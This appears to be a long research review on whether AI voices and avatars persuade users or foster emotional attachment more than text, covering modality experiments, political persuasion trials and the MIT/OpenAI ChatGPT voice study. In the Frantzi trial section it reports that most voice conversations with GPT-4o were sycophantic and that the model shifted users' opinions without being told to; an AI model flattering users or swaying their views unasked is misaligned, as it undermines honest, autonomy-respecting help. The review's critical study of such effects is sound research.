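Faces may still have a small effect. Among people who disagreed with the speaker, ratings for video were slightly higher than those for sound in all three experiments, on both sets of traits. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but a small real effect would produce a similar pattern. The faces also belonged to ordinary volunteers talking to a camera, whereas an avatar's designer can choose the face, make it as attractive as they like, and have it smile whenever the user does.

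Some older work on avatars suggests that movement is what matters. In one study that Gedeus and colleagues cite, an agent that only nodded got better social ratings than one that only murmured, though an agent that did both was also rated highly. The thinking gestures in virtual reality are a similar case, but those characters moved and spoke together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the movement contributed.

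A face can also make users uncomfortable if it looks or behaves almost, but not quite, like a human's, an effect called the "uncanny valley". Gedeus and colleagues warn that an unnatural or badly timed nod could deepen this discomfort in an emotional conversation, and they cite a finding that men find humanlike agents more uncanny than women do. In the short run, this discomfort probably gives users some protection, since few people grow close to a face that disturbs them. But relying on it in a spec would be unwise, because companies that sell avatars are trying to eliminate it.

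So there is less evidence for treating avatars differently from voices than for treating voices differently from text. A company could reasonably give an avatar rules about gaze and smiling, because only an avatar has eyes and a mouth. But the experiments so far don't show that a face changes impressions enough for an avatar to need stricter principles as well.

### Whether people treat machines as people

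Much of the evidence above comes from people judging other people. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people react in the same way to machines that give similar social cues, because the human brain evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. On their account these reactions are automatic, occur in everyone, and don't fade with experience. Researchers call this theory Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

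In early experiments, people preferred a computer that flattered them, and they thought better of a computer that praised other computers than of one that praised itself, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of animated agents designed to motivate users. *Talking body* describes another early experiment, in which people rated a computer more highly when the researchers called it a teammate.

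The best-known test concerned politeness. A computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them, and told them it had done an excellent job as a tutor. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. In 1994, with about ten people in each group, those who answered on the same computer gave it 5.6 and the others gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite to it.

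Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the two groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. Hardly anyone in 1994 had used a computer that behaved socially, but by 2022 such computers were familiar. If so, people will eventually stop treating chatbots and virtual characters as social actors too.

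Heyselaar acknowledges several other possible explanations. People now assume that computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The experiment also tested only politeness, and people may respond socially to computers in other ways.

The failure to replicate seriously weakens the claim that these reactions are universal and permanent. It weakens the idea that people respond socially to a warm voice less, because the 1994 researchers deliberately removed almost every human cue. Their computer had no voice or face and never called itself "I", and Heyselaar's replication kept this design. A present-day voice model has most of the cues this computer lacked.

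Heyselaar supports the novelty explanation with five other studies. The effect appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005, with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and with a lost robot that asked for help in 2016. It did not appear with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. Apart from the robots, which gave mixed results, only the machines that talked produced the effect, so modality fits these findings about as well as novelty does. Five studies can't settle which explanation is right, but someone who wants separate defaults for speech could fairly cite them.

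Other researchers have tried to keep the theory by revising it. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, proposed that people learn habits specific to machines instead of reusing the ones they have for other people. This would explain why someone might thank a voice assistant and then cut it off mid-sentence. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies to Heyselaar more directly, arguing that language models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. To the extent that people's social responses depend on novelty, however, they should fade as people get used to language models.

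The 2025 and 2026 experiments on delay and backchannels can't show which of these views is right. Both used language models that worked from transcribed speech, and both measured first impressions. If Heyselaar is right, first impressions of a new voice model will overstate its social effect on people who have used it for a year. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability each time. Those ratings are averages, so a few people may still have grown steadily more attached.

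## Experiments on whether spoken AI persuades more than written AI

Listeners judged job candidates more intelligent than readers did, but people can think well of a speaker and still disagree with them. To find out whether listeners are also easier to persuade, researchers have to measure opinions or choices. Psychologists have done this with human speakers since the 1930s. There are many large trials of AI in text, a few in speech, and very few that compare the two.

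### Easy arguments, hard arguments and likeable speakers

In a 1969 review, the psychologist William McGuire noted that speech usually persuaded people more than print, even though people understood print better. On his account, people are persuaded when they take in a message (reception) and then accept it (yielding). If listeners take in less than readers but change their minds more, they must yield much more readily.

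Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, found that the older evidence for speech was weaker than reviewers had claimed, and ran an experiment to see when each step matters. The 252 student participants thought they were evaluating a law school's training programme. Each read, heard on tape or watched on video a law student's argument that a company should not have to compensate its workers for a lost Christmas bonus. The argument was about 955 words long, and everyone had about seven minutes. Sentences averaged 20 words in the easy version and 30 in the hard version, which also replaced "wage increase" with "wage accretion".

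Another 47 students gave their opinions without reading or hearing the argument. The table shows how much more each group sided with the company than these students did, on a 15-point scale.

| Medium | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

Video was most persuasive with the easy argument, and writing with the hard one. The overall pattern was statistically reliable, but when the formats were compared within each version, only writing's lead over audio for the hard argument passed Chaiken's strict threshold.

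The hard argument seems to have failed in speech because people who heard or watched it remembered less of it and found the experience unpleasant. Memory and pleasantness predicted opinion change about equally well. Readers remembered more, probably because seven minutes gave many of them time to reread difficult passages.

OpenAI's 2025 guideline that spoken answers should be short and conversational makes a voice model more likely to give answers that are easy to understand. If Chaiken's pattern holds for AI, the guideline also makes the model more persuasive in speech, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

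Chaiken found that readers thought the law student was more expert than listeners or viewers did, which conflicts with the hiring experiments. This may be because the speaker was an amateur actor who was told to sound doubtful in half of the performances. Still, the result suggests that a voice doesn't automatically make an argument seem cleverer.

In a later experiment (1983), Chaiken and Alice Eagly varied how likeable the speaker was. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on audiotape and videotape than in print, and the unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), a textbook chapter, gives persuaders similar advice but recommends audio as well as print for speakers people dislike. The two therefore differ on whether a voice without a face is enough for likeability to affect persuasion. This matters for AI because companies choose voices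 that people will like.

### Persuading with the voice alone

Chaiken's actor also delivered each argument both confidently and hesitantly. Participants noticed the difference, and the confident delivery was slightly more persuasive, but the effect was not significant.

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, got a clearer result by letting people persuade in their own way. In the first of four experiments, 24 people read the same product review aloud twice, once normally and once as if trying to get a listener to buy the product. Other participants each heard one recording and rated how likely they would be to buy the product and how satisfied they would be with it. Half of them also learned that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

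Across the experiments, speakers who tried to persuade with their voices influenced listeners' choices as well as their attitudes. They tended to speak louder and to vary their volume more, which made them sound confident. Listeners could notice the attempt and still be swayed, because the speaker sounded surer of the message and no less sincere. People are usually warier of persuasive wording. The finding counts against an explanation Van Zant and Berger had considered, that vocal attempts work because nobody notices them.

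Other vocal features affect persuasion less reliably. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reviews past work in which faster speech sometimes helped persuasion and sometimes hindered it. A developer therefore could not count on making a voice more persuasive by speeding it up.

Van Zant and Berger compared different ways of speaking, not speech with text, so their work bears on a different part of a spec. A voice model might say "I'm not certain" in a loud, assured voice, and the assurance could sway people despite the words. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI already asked its models to express uncertainty. A rule that a model should sound only as confident as it is would apply the same principle to delivery.

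### Trials of AI that talks

The largest trial of spoken AI persuasion, *The Sound of Persuasion*, also compared voices with each other. Researchers at Brigham Young University had AI agents talk by phone with 4,300 people and try to change their views on a political topic. They gave every agent the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. When the speakers are human, men and women usually differ in their arguments as well as their voices, so it is hard to tell which difference listeners are reacting to. The shared prompt largely removed that problem.

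On average, male and female voices were equally persuasive. But female voices became less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male voices did not. A developer could therefore make a campaign product more persuasive on some topics by choosing a different preset voice, without changing the prompt. The experiment didn't include typed conversations, so it doesn't show whether either voice is more or less persuasive than text.

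For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI compared how persuasive its voice model and humans were. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured shifts in party preference. Audio clips from GPT-4o had 78 percent of the effect of human clips, and live conversations with it had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a human. Both AI effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI had found GPT-4o's written arguments about as persuasive as human ones overall, but the voice tests used a different measure, so the results don't show whether the model argued better in writing. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

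*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated feminism from 0 (hasn't gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far), then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions, or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead.

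A model assigned the view that feminism hadn't gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view compared with the control group. A model assigned the opposite view moved them 0.38 points the other way, and one with no assigned view moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". So a voice assistant can shift opinions in an ordinary conversation without being told to.

Frantzi and colleagues also looked at sycophancy, meaning flattery and the avoidance of real disagreement. Users found the model more persuasive in sycophantic conversations, but sycophancy had no detectable link with how much their views changed. This is a weak test because at least 87 percent of conversations in every condition were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The measure also left out soothing tones of voice, because another AI model judged sycophancy from transcripts.

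The paper describes its system as full-duplex because users could interrupt it, but the system was cascaded, with GPT-4o as the language model. A model that controls its own tone and timing might persuade more or less than this system did.

### What text chatbots can do

Claims that speech makes AI more persuasive should be judged against how persuasive AI already is in text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well 19 models persuaded people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. Training models for persuasion increased their effect by as much as 51 percent, and better prompting increased it by as much as 27 percent. Personalising the arguments or using a larger model made less difference. The successful methods worked by getting models to produce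 more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

Before elections in three countries, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters debate chatbots in typed conversations, which lasted roughly six minutes according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the chatbots moved candidate ratings by an average of about ten points in Canada and Poland and a little over two in the United States. The US effect may have been smaller because Americans had firmer views about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the shift was roughly 10 to 14 points. Scientific American adds that the bots persuaded less when they gave no evidence, and that many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

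*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, typed conversations with chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Text was therefore more persuasive than a person who could be seen and heard, but the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer objections, so the result is better evidence about the effect of conversation than about the effect of medium.

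Text chatbots have also been more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In its four experiments, participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

Most of this work suggests that AI persuades people mainly through facts, but Chen and colleagues found an exception. They gave some chatbots the same information-heavy prompt that had worked for Hackenburg and colleagues. Overall it made no clear difference, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much people said they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved, but not whether they acted. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

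Findings about wording in text may not apply to speech either. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared forceful and hesitant language in print, audio and video. The medium changed how much the style affected people's attitudes to the speaker's recommendation, but not how much it affected their view of the speaker.

### Direct comparisons of text, voice and avatar

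The obvious experiment would give everyone the same words from the same AI and vary only whether people read the words, hear them or see a face speak them. Such trials are very rare. Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents "sparse", and each of the closest trials fails to control for something important.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with 32 people in text and 24 in audio. Both groups changed their minds more than a control group did. The samples are far too small to show which medium persuades more, and people in the audio group could read a transcript as they listened.

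*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a larger trial from the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 576 people to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars, or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All five AI systems had the same facts about packaging, and participants assigned to one talked to it for at least five minutes. Everyone did a simulated shopping task before and after, choosing between products with more and less packaging in four categories.

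The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary identity and parallel instructions. People who talked to the woman chose an average of 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.7. Their environmental attitudes didn't improve significantly more. None of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause than having no conversation did.

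This is the best evidence so far that an AI with a voice and a face can influence people more than one that uses only text, but it has several weaknesses. The avatar added speech, a synthetic voice and a face together, so any of these could have produced the effect. The wording also differed, because each system composed its own replies. And the text chatbot was unusually ineffective, with almost exactly the same result as no conversation. Chen and colleagues' chatbots, which were told to persuade, shifted opinions by a large margin, so a more forceful text chatbot might have matched the avatar.

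Participants also rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7 each, so greater trust in the speaker is unlikely to explain the avatar's advantage. Access to facts doesn't explain it either, since both had the same ones. People may have paid more attention in a spoken conversation, or felt more as though someone was watching them shop.

The split between choices and attitudes resembles the finding about petitions, where the things that changed people's minds weren't the things that got them to act. If this pattern is general, trials that measure only opinions could miss much of the effect of a voice or face. But choosing between pictures of shampoo is a modest kind of action, and the lack of any effect on donations is another reason for caution.

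The advantage also became less certain with time. About two months later, after some participants had done another session, the unnamed woman's group no longer differed reliably from people who had no conversation, and the whale's group was the only one that did. Half the participants had left by then, so the trial could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also cite a trial of Future You, a system that lets people talk to a simulation of their older selves. Its text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. In another study they cite, giving an agent a body made it seem more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. The few direct comparisons have mixed results, so it would be premature to write a stricter rule on persuasion for avatars based on one shopping task.

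### Whether warmth helps

A text experiment gives some reason to doubt that warmth is what makes persuasive voices dangerous, as people who worry about them often assume. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to judge a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but in some conditions it was warm, with friendly greetings, praise for the question and emoji. In some it also related its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

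Warmth had no significant effect on trust. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. An assistant with both warmth and personal references was about as persuasive as one with neither. The effect of warmth alone is somewhat uncertain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

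More than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whatever the assistant's tone. Even a neutral assistant was very influential, so a rule that only made models less warm would have done little to protect these people.

Emoji are a poor substitute for a warm voice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emoji may have made the assistant look less competent in a formal setting, and a gentle voice needn't do that. They also measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust. People with more trust in its competence moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so it may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. But if trust in competence drives persuasion, the finding that a voice makes people seem more intelligent is more worrying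 than the voice's warmth.

### How many facts fit into six minutes

If people are persuaded by facts, speech should persuade less than text, because it delivers facts more slowly than most people read. Speech could still have the advantage if persuasion depends on trust in the speaker. A rough calculation, based on the six minutes of a typical conversation in Lin and colleagues' trials, shows how large the disadvantage from slower delivery might be.

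Chaiken's actor spoke 955 words in about seven minutes, or 136 a minute. At that rate, a model that talked for six minutes without a pause would say 819 words. It would say fewer in a conversation, where the user talks too. Frantzi and colleagues recorded an average of 1,310 words in 10.37 minutes, or 758 words in six minutes for both speakers together. If the model spoke two-thirds of those words, it would say 505.

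Suppose the user in a typed conversation spends two minutes typing and four minutes reading at 240 words a minute, a plausible speed for an adult reading easy prose. The user then reads 960 of the model's words. Suppose also that a model makes one factual claim every 40 words, or one for every two of Chaiken's easy sentences.

| Six minutes of | Model's words | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken speech | 819 | 20 |
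| Spoken conversation | 505 | 13 |
| Typed conversation | 960 | 24 |

On these figures, a typed conversation delivers nearly twice as many claims as a spoken one. The two would be level if the reader slowed to about 126 words a minute. Text would also lose its advantage if the reader skimmed and took in only half the words. Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in one experiment and 757 in the other, which would be about 15 and 19 claims. That is a smaller advantage over speech, though those conversations may have been shorter than six minutes.

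How much each side talks also matters. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), interviewees gave much longer answers by voice than by text. Longer answers are useful to an interviewer but leave a persuader less time to speak. However, people who tell a voice model more about themselves also give it more information to use in persuading them.

Even with equal words and equal time, Chaiken's readers recalled an average of 2.37 arguments and the listeners 1.98, so the gap in claims people remember could be wider than the table suggests. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of claims, each spoken claim would need to be nearly twice as persuasive as a written one for speech to match text. Persuasion probably rises more slowly than that, since the twentieth fact about packaging is unlikely to add as much as the first. A voice might then need only a modest advantage in trust to persuade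 more than text.

Speech could also make false claims harder to catch, since a listener can't look back at a doubtful figure as a reader can. A voice product could show its main claims and sources on a screen, which would be a sensible default even if speech is no more persuasive than text.

### The experiment that would settle it

To separate facts from trust, researchers would have to vary them independently. One language model could write all the replies, and every participant could type their side of the conversation, so that only the presentation of the replies differed. There would be five groups:

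- One group would read the replies at their own pace.
- Another would read them as captions that appear at speaking speed.
- A third would hear them in a flat synthetic voice.
- A fourth would hear them in an expressive voice.
- The last would see an avatar speak them in the same expressive voice.

Half of each group would get replies full of factual claims, and the other half replies of the same length with few. If persuasion depends mainly on facts, the factual replies should be more persuasive in every group, and people who read at their own pace should change their views at least as much as listeners. If trust matters more, the expressive voice should persuade more than the captions even when there are few facts, and its advantage should be largest among people who trust the speaker most. Comparing the flat voice with the captions would show the effect of sound at the same speed. Comparing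 the avatar with the expressive voice would show the effect of adding a face, which the MIT trial couldn't show.

The words wouldn't stay identical for long, because people answer differently and the model has to respond. The researchers could give everyone the same opening argument and measure opinions before and after the conversation. They should also include a real choice, such as signing a petition, and repeat the measurements some weeks later. A second version would fix the time at six minutes and let the number of words vary, since that is closer to how people use these products.

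The experiment would need to be large. The MIT trial had about 95 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. A difference of 0.1 would still matter in a product with a billion users, but detecting it reliably would take about 1,570 people per group, or some 7,900 across five groups. Chen and colleagues recruited more than twice that many for text alone.

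## Trials and usage data on attachment to text, voice and avatar systems

A chatbot can change someone's opinion in six minutes, but attachment usually takes longer to form, so researchers have to follow people for weeks or study how they already use a product. Emotional reliance is also harder to measure than an opinion. Some researchers ask people how upset they would be without the chatbot, while others search conversations for pet names and signs of loneliness. The two methods have produced conflicting results for voice.

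The main randomised trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that voice seemed slightly better for people than text, at least when used in moderation. By October they had revised the paper, and the new abstract no longer reports this advantage.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

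Fang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial in which they asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant one of three forms of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT during the trial.

People in the text condition used ChatGPT with its default behaviour. A prompt made the neutral voice more professional, and another made the engaging voice more responsive and expressive. People in both voice groups were also randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

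Some participants could talk about anything. Others got a new personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), time with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

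Participants were 40 years old on average. About 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and a similar share had never used a companion chatbot. After a week of the trial, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. So the trial mostly shows how voice affects ordinary adults who are new to it. It provides little evidence about teenagers or people who already think of a chatbot as a partner, and it didn't test avatars.

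### How long people talked

| Form of ChatGPT | Average daily use | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 28% more |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 42% more |

People spent significantly more time with the voice versions than with text. Fang and colleagues assigned the forms at random, so the difference can't be due to more talkative people choosing voice.

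It is less clear that the extra minutes show a stronger attachment, because listening is slower than reading, and a voice user could spend longer than a text user and still take in less. The two voices are easier to compare with each other. People spent about 36 seconds a day (11 percent) more with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, a modest increase from making a model more emotionally engaging.

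The average participant spent only about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over 28 days, and the engaging-voice group spent just 51 minutes more than the text group. Text users averaged less than the five minutes a day they had agreed to. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, or almost 13 hours in total, but few people came near that. A trial of this size and length could easily find no average effect of voice, and that result would not show what happens to someone who talks to ChatGPT for two hours every night.

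### The advantage for voice

In the March paper, Fang and colleagues predicted each person's final scores from their starting scores, age, gender, form of chatbot, kind of conversation and daily use. At the same level of daily use, both voice groups were significantly less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use than the text group. The engaging-voice group also spent slightly more time with other people, but that difference was not statistically significant.

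Emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. This is roughly the opposite of what someone who fears warm voices would expect.

Holding daily use constant is a problem because voice itself increased daily use. Six minutes a day with ChatGPT was about average for someone using the engaging voice but well above average for someone typing, so a person who typed for that long was probably unusually keen on the chatbot and perhaps had more reason to be. The regression therefore tends to compare ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, which biases the results in favour of voice.

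It also removes one of the main ways voice could do harm. If a voice makes people stay longer and staying longer is bad for them, the extra time is part of the voice's effect.

The March figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Longer daily use went with higher scores for loneliness (a coefficient of 0.03), emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). These are assumed here to be changes per extra minute a day, because the researchers plotted use in minutes. Compared with the text group, the neutral-voice group talked for 1.21 more minutes a day and the engaging-voice group for 1.81 more. For each voice, the table adds back the score that would go with those extra minutes to the difference from text. Negative numbers favour voice.

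| Outcome | Neutral voice, equal time | Neutral voice, with extra time | Engaging voice, equal time | Engaging voice, with extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

On these assumptions, voice's advantage disappears in every row. It seems likely that some people used ChatGPT more because they were already becoming dependent on it, in which case the totals make voice look worse than it is. But they still show how much voice's advantage depended on comparing people who had talked for equal lengths of time.

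### The reversal at high use

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the effect of voice changed as people used it more. With the neutral voice, each step up in daily use was associated with a larger drop in time with other people than among text users (a difference of 0.05) and a larger rise in problematic use (0.03). The engaging voice also lost its advantages at high use, but without a comparable reversal.

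On the measure of problematic use, the neutral voice's advantage over text was 0.03 when the researchers ignored any change in it with daily use. That is roughly its advantage at the average use of 5.32 minutes a day. If the advantage shrank by 0.03 for each further minute, it would reach zero at about 6.3 minutes, or anywhere from about 6.0 to 6.7 given the rounding in the published coefficients. "High use" in this trial could therefore mean one minute a day more than average.

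This estimate counts against the simple view that a cooler voice is safer, and a designer who had read only the March paper might reasonably have given heavy users the warmer voice. The estimate is not a sound basis for setting a time limit.

The results for conversation topic were also surprising. With time held constant, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence, a finding OpenAI repeated in its summary. A spec that steered users away from their feelings and towards non-personal topics such as the history of technology might therefore have made some of them more reliant.

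### What the revision kept

The revised paper is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions." Those conditions included both the form of chatbot and the kind of conversation, so neither the advantage for voice nor the surprising results about topics should now count as established. The abstract also does not mention the reversal for the neutral voice.

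Fang and colleagues still report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever form they used, and that people who trusted it more or felt more socially drawn to it were more emotionally dependent and more prone to problematic use. They also still report that the chatbot and its users behaved differently across the conditions, though this did not lead to detectable differences in loneliness or dependence.

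Some of the March results had looked more certain than a trial of this size would normally allow. The neutral voice's 0.04-point advantage on loneliness, for example, had a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 trials. About 327 people used each form of the chatbot. Their starting loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77, and each extra point at the start predicted an extra 0.88 at the end. If final scores varied about as much as starting ones, a gap of 0.04 should have had an unremarkable p-value of around 0.16. Counting several records from one participant as if they came from different people would explain the difference, but there may be another explanation.

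The engaging voice's advantage of 0.11 on emotional dependence holds up better under the same check, which would give it a p-value of about 0.003. That result still depends on holding time constant, so the unequal use of text and voice could account for it.

On the same assumptions, the trial had a good chance of detecting differences between two forms as small as about 0.08 points on loneliness and 0.10 on emotional dependence, on scales three or four points long. The null result in the revision is therefore decent evidence that using voice instead of text for five or six minutes a day over a month makes little difference to the average adult.

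A trial group of 327 people provides very poor evidence about rare harm. If a voice caused severe dependence in one user in 1,000, a group that size would have only a 28 percent chance of including one such person. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If they had all used voice, harm at that rate would have affected more than 400,000 of them.

### What the design leaves out

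Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can be used to compare voice with text but not to tell whether either is better than using no chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

Participants also had to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day, but any use beyond that was voluntary rather than randomly assigned, so heavy use may have caused the bad outcomes or resulted from them. A quarrel with a partner in the second week could also have led a participant to talk to ChatGPT more, see fewer people and feel lonelier. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people. OpenAI likewise says that the associations with long daily use, and with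 a tendency to become attached in relationships, are not causal.

The trial's most serious gap for rules about tone of voice is that its prompts changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. The engaging voice was more expressive in both wording and intonation. The neutral voice was more formal than default ChatGPT, so it differed from the text version in personality as well as medium. Even if the engaging voice's March advantage had held up, the trial could not have shown whether the sound or the wording caused it. The trial would have needed a default voice and an engaging text version to separate the two.

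The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, and predates GPT-Live. A full-duplex model that makes listening sounds while a user talks about a bad day might attract people in ways the older voice didn't, or it might just interrupt them less.

### What people do when they choose for themselves

Voice use looks far more emotional in ChatGPT usage data than in the trial. For a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers that use a language model to look for emotional cues. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or potential dependence. The other twenty check for more specific cues, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant calling the user "sweetie", and run only if a related theme is present.

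The researchers first applied these classifiers to 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

A ratio that large could arise even if voice had no effect on people. Suppose users have ten emotional conversations in text and ten in voice, but also use text for 990 practical tasks, such as fixing spreadsheets, and voice for only 90, such as converting cups to grams. Then 1% of text conversations and 10% of voice conversations would be emotional, only because people used text for more of their practical tasks.

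Turn-taking could also inflate the ratio. Someone typing may put several questions in one message, while a speaker asks them one at a time. The standard version of the method flags a whole conversation if even one message contains an emotional cue. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the classifiers towards false positives in long conversations, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

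The comparison between ChatGPT's two voice modes is more useful for judging the effect of delivery. Standard voice was a cascaded system, while advanced voice used a turn-based audio model that could respond to a user's tone. Advanced voice had slightly fewer emotional conversations, the opposite of what we would expect if expressive delivery drew emotion out of people. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not have got used to advanced voice yet. It is also possible that people who want to talk about their feelings choose to speak aloud and don't much mind which system answers.

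The classifiers processed transcripts, so they would also have missed emotion audible only in the voice. The true difference between voice and text could therefore be larger than measured, and the older mode's small lead over the newer one might even result from this omission.

### Why heavy voice users may differ before they start

Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of advanced voice for three months. Each day, they listed the 1,000 users who had sent the most advanced voice messages, and anyone who made the list once stayed in the study. For comparison, they took a random sample of other advanced voice users.

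Both groups therefore used voice, so the comparison is between heavy and lighter users and can't show how voice users differ from people who type. Every classifier detected more emotional cues in the heavy users' conversations. Across the study, a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest cues, while most conversations were fairly neutral or practical.

Heavy users might have been different from the beginning for several reasons. People who live alone can talk aloud for an hour without disturbing anyone. Someone who is lonely, can't sleep or finds typing difficult has more reason to choose voice and to keep going. The daily list also picks up people on their most talkative day, which may have been a very bad day for some of them. A chart of voice use against loneliness might therefore slope steeply upwards without showing that voice made them lonely.

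In mid-November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 others answered a short survey. Their answers were broadly similar, but heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of each group held these views. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress at the idea of ChatGPT's voice or personality changing, which gives some support to a rule like OpenAI's that a model should keep its preset voice.

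The survey probably missed some of the people whose answers mattered most. It appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, but advanced voice was at first available only on phones, so someone who talked to ChatGPT only through the phone app would never have seen the survey. People who did see it could also ignore it.

Phang and colleagues had expected real-time speech to produce more emotional use than text and to affect users' well-being more. Their usage data were consistent with more emotional use in speech but didn't show that speech caused it. For well-being, they relied on the four-week trial and repeated its March finding that voice was associated with better well-being at equal levels of use. Their paper therefore doesn't independently support that finding, which no longer appears in the revised abstract.

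### Closeness in a single conversation

In a small experiment by the AI therapy company Limbic, *Voice-based AI therapy agents build stronger therapeutic relationships than text-based AI agents*, 30 British adults each had two short conversations about personal concerns with an AI agent, one typed and one spoken. The prompts were identical, so the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the medium than the MIT and OpenAI trial, which gave the voice a different personality.

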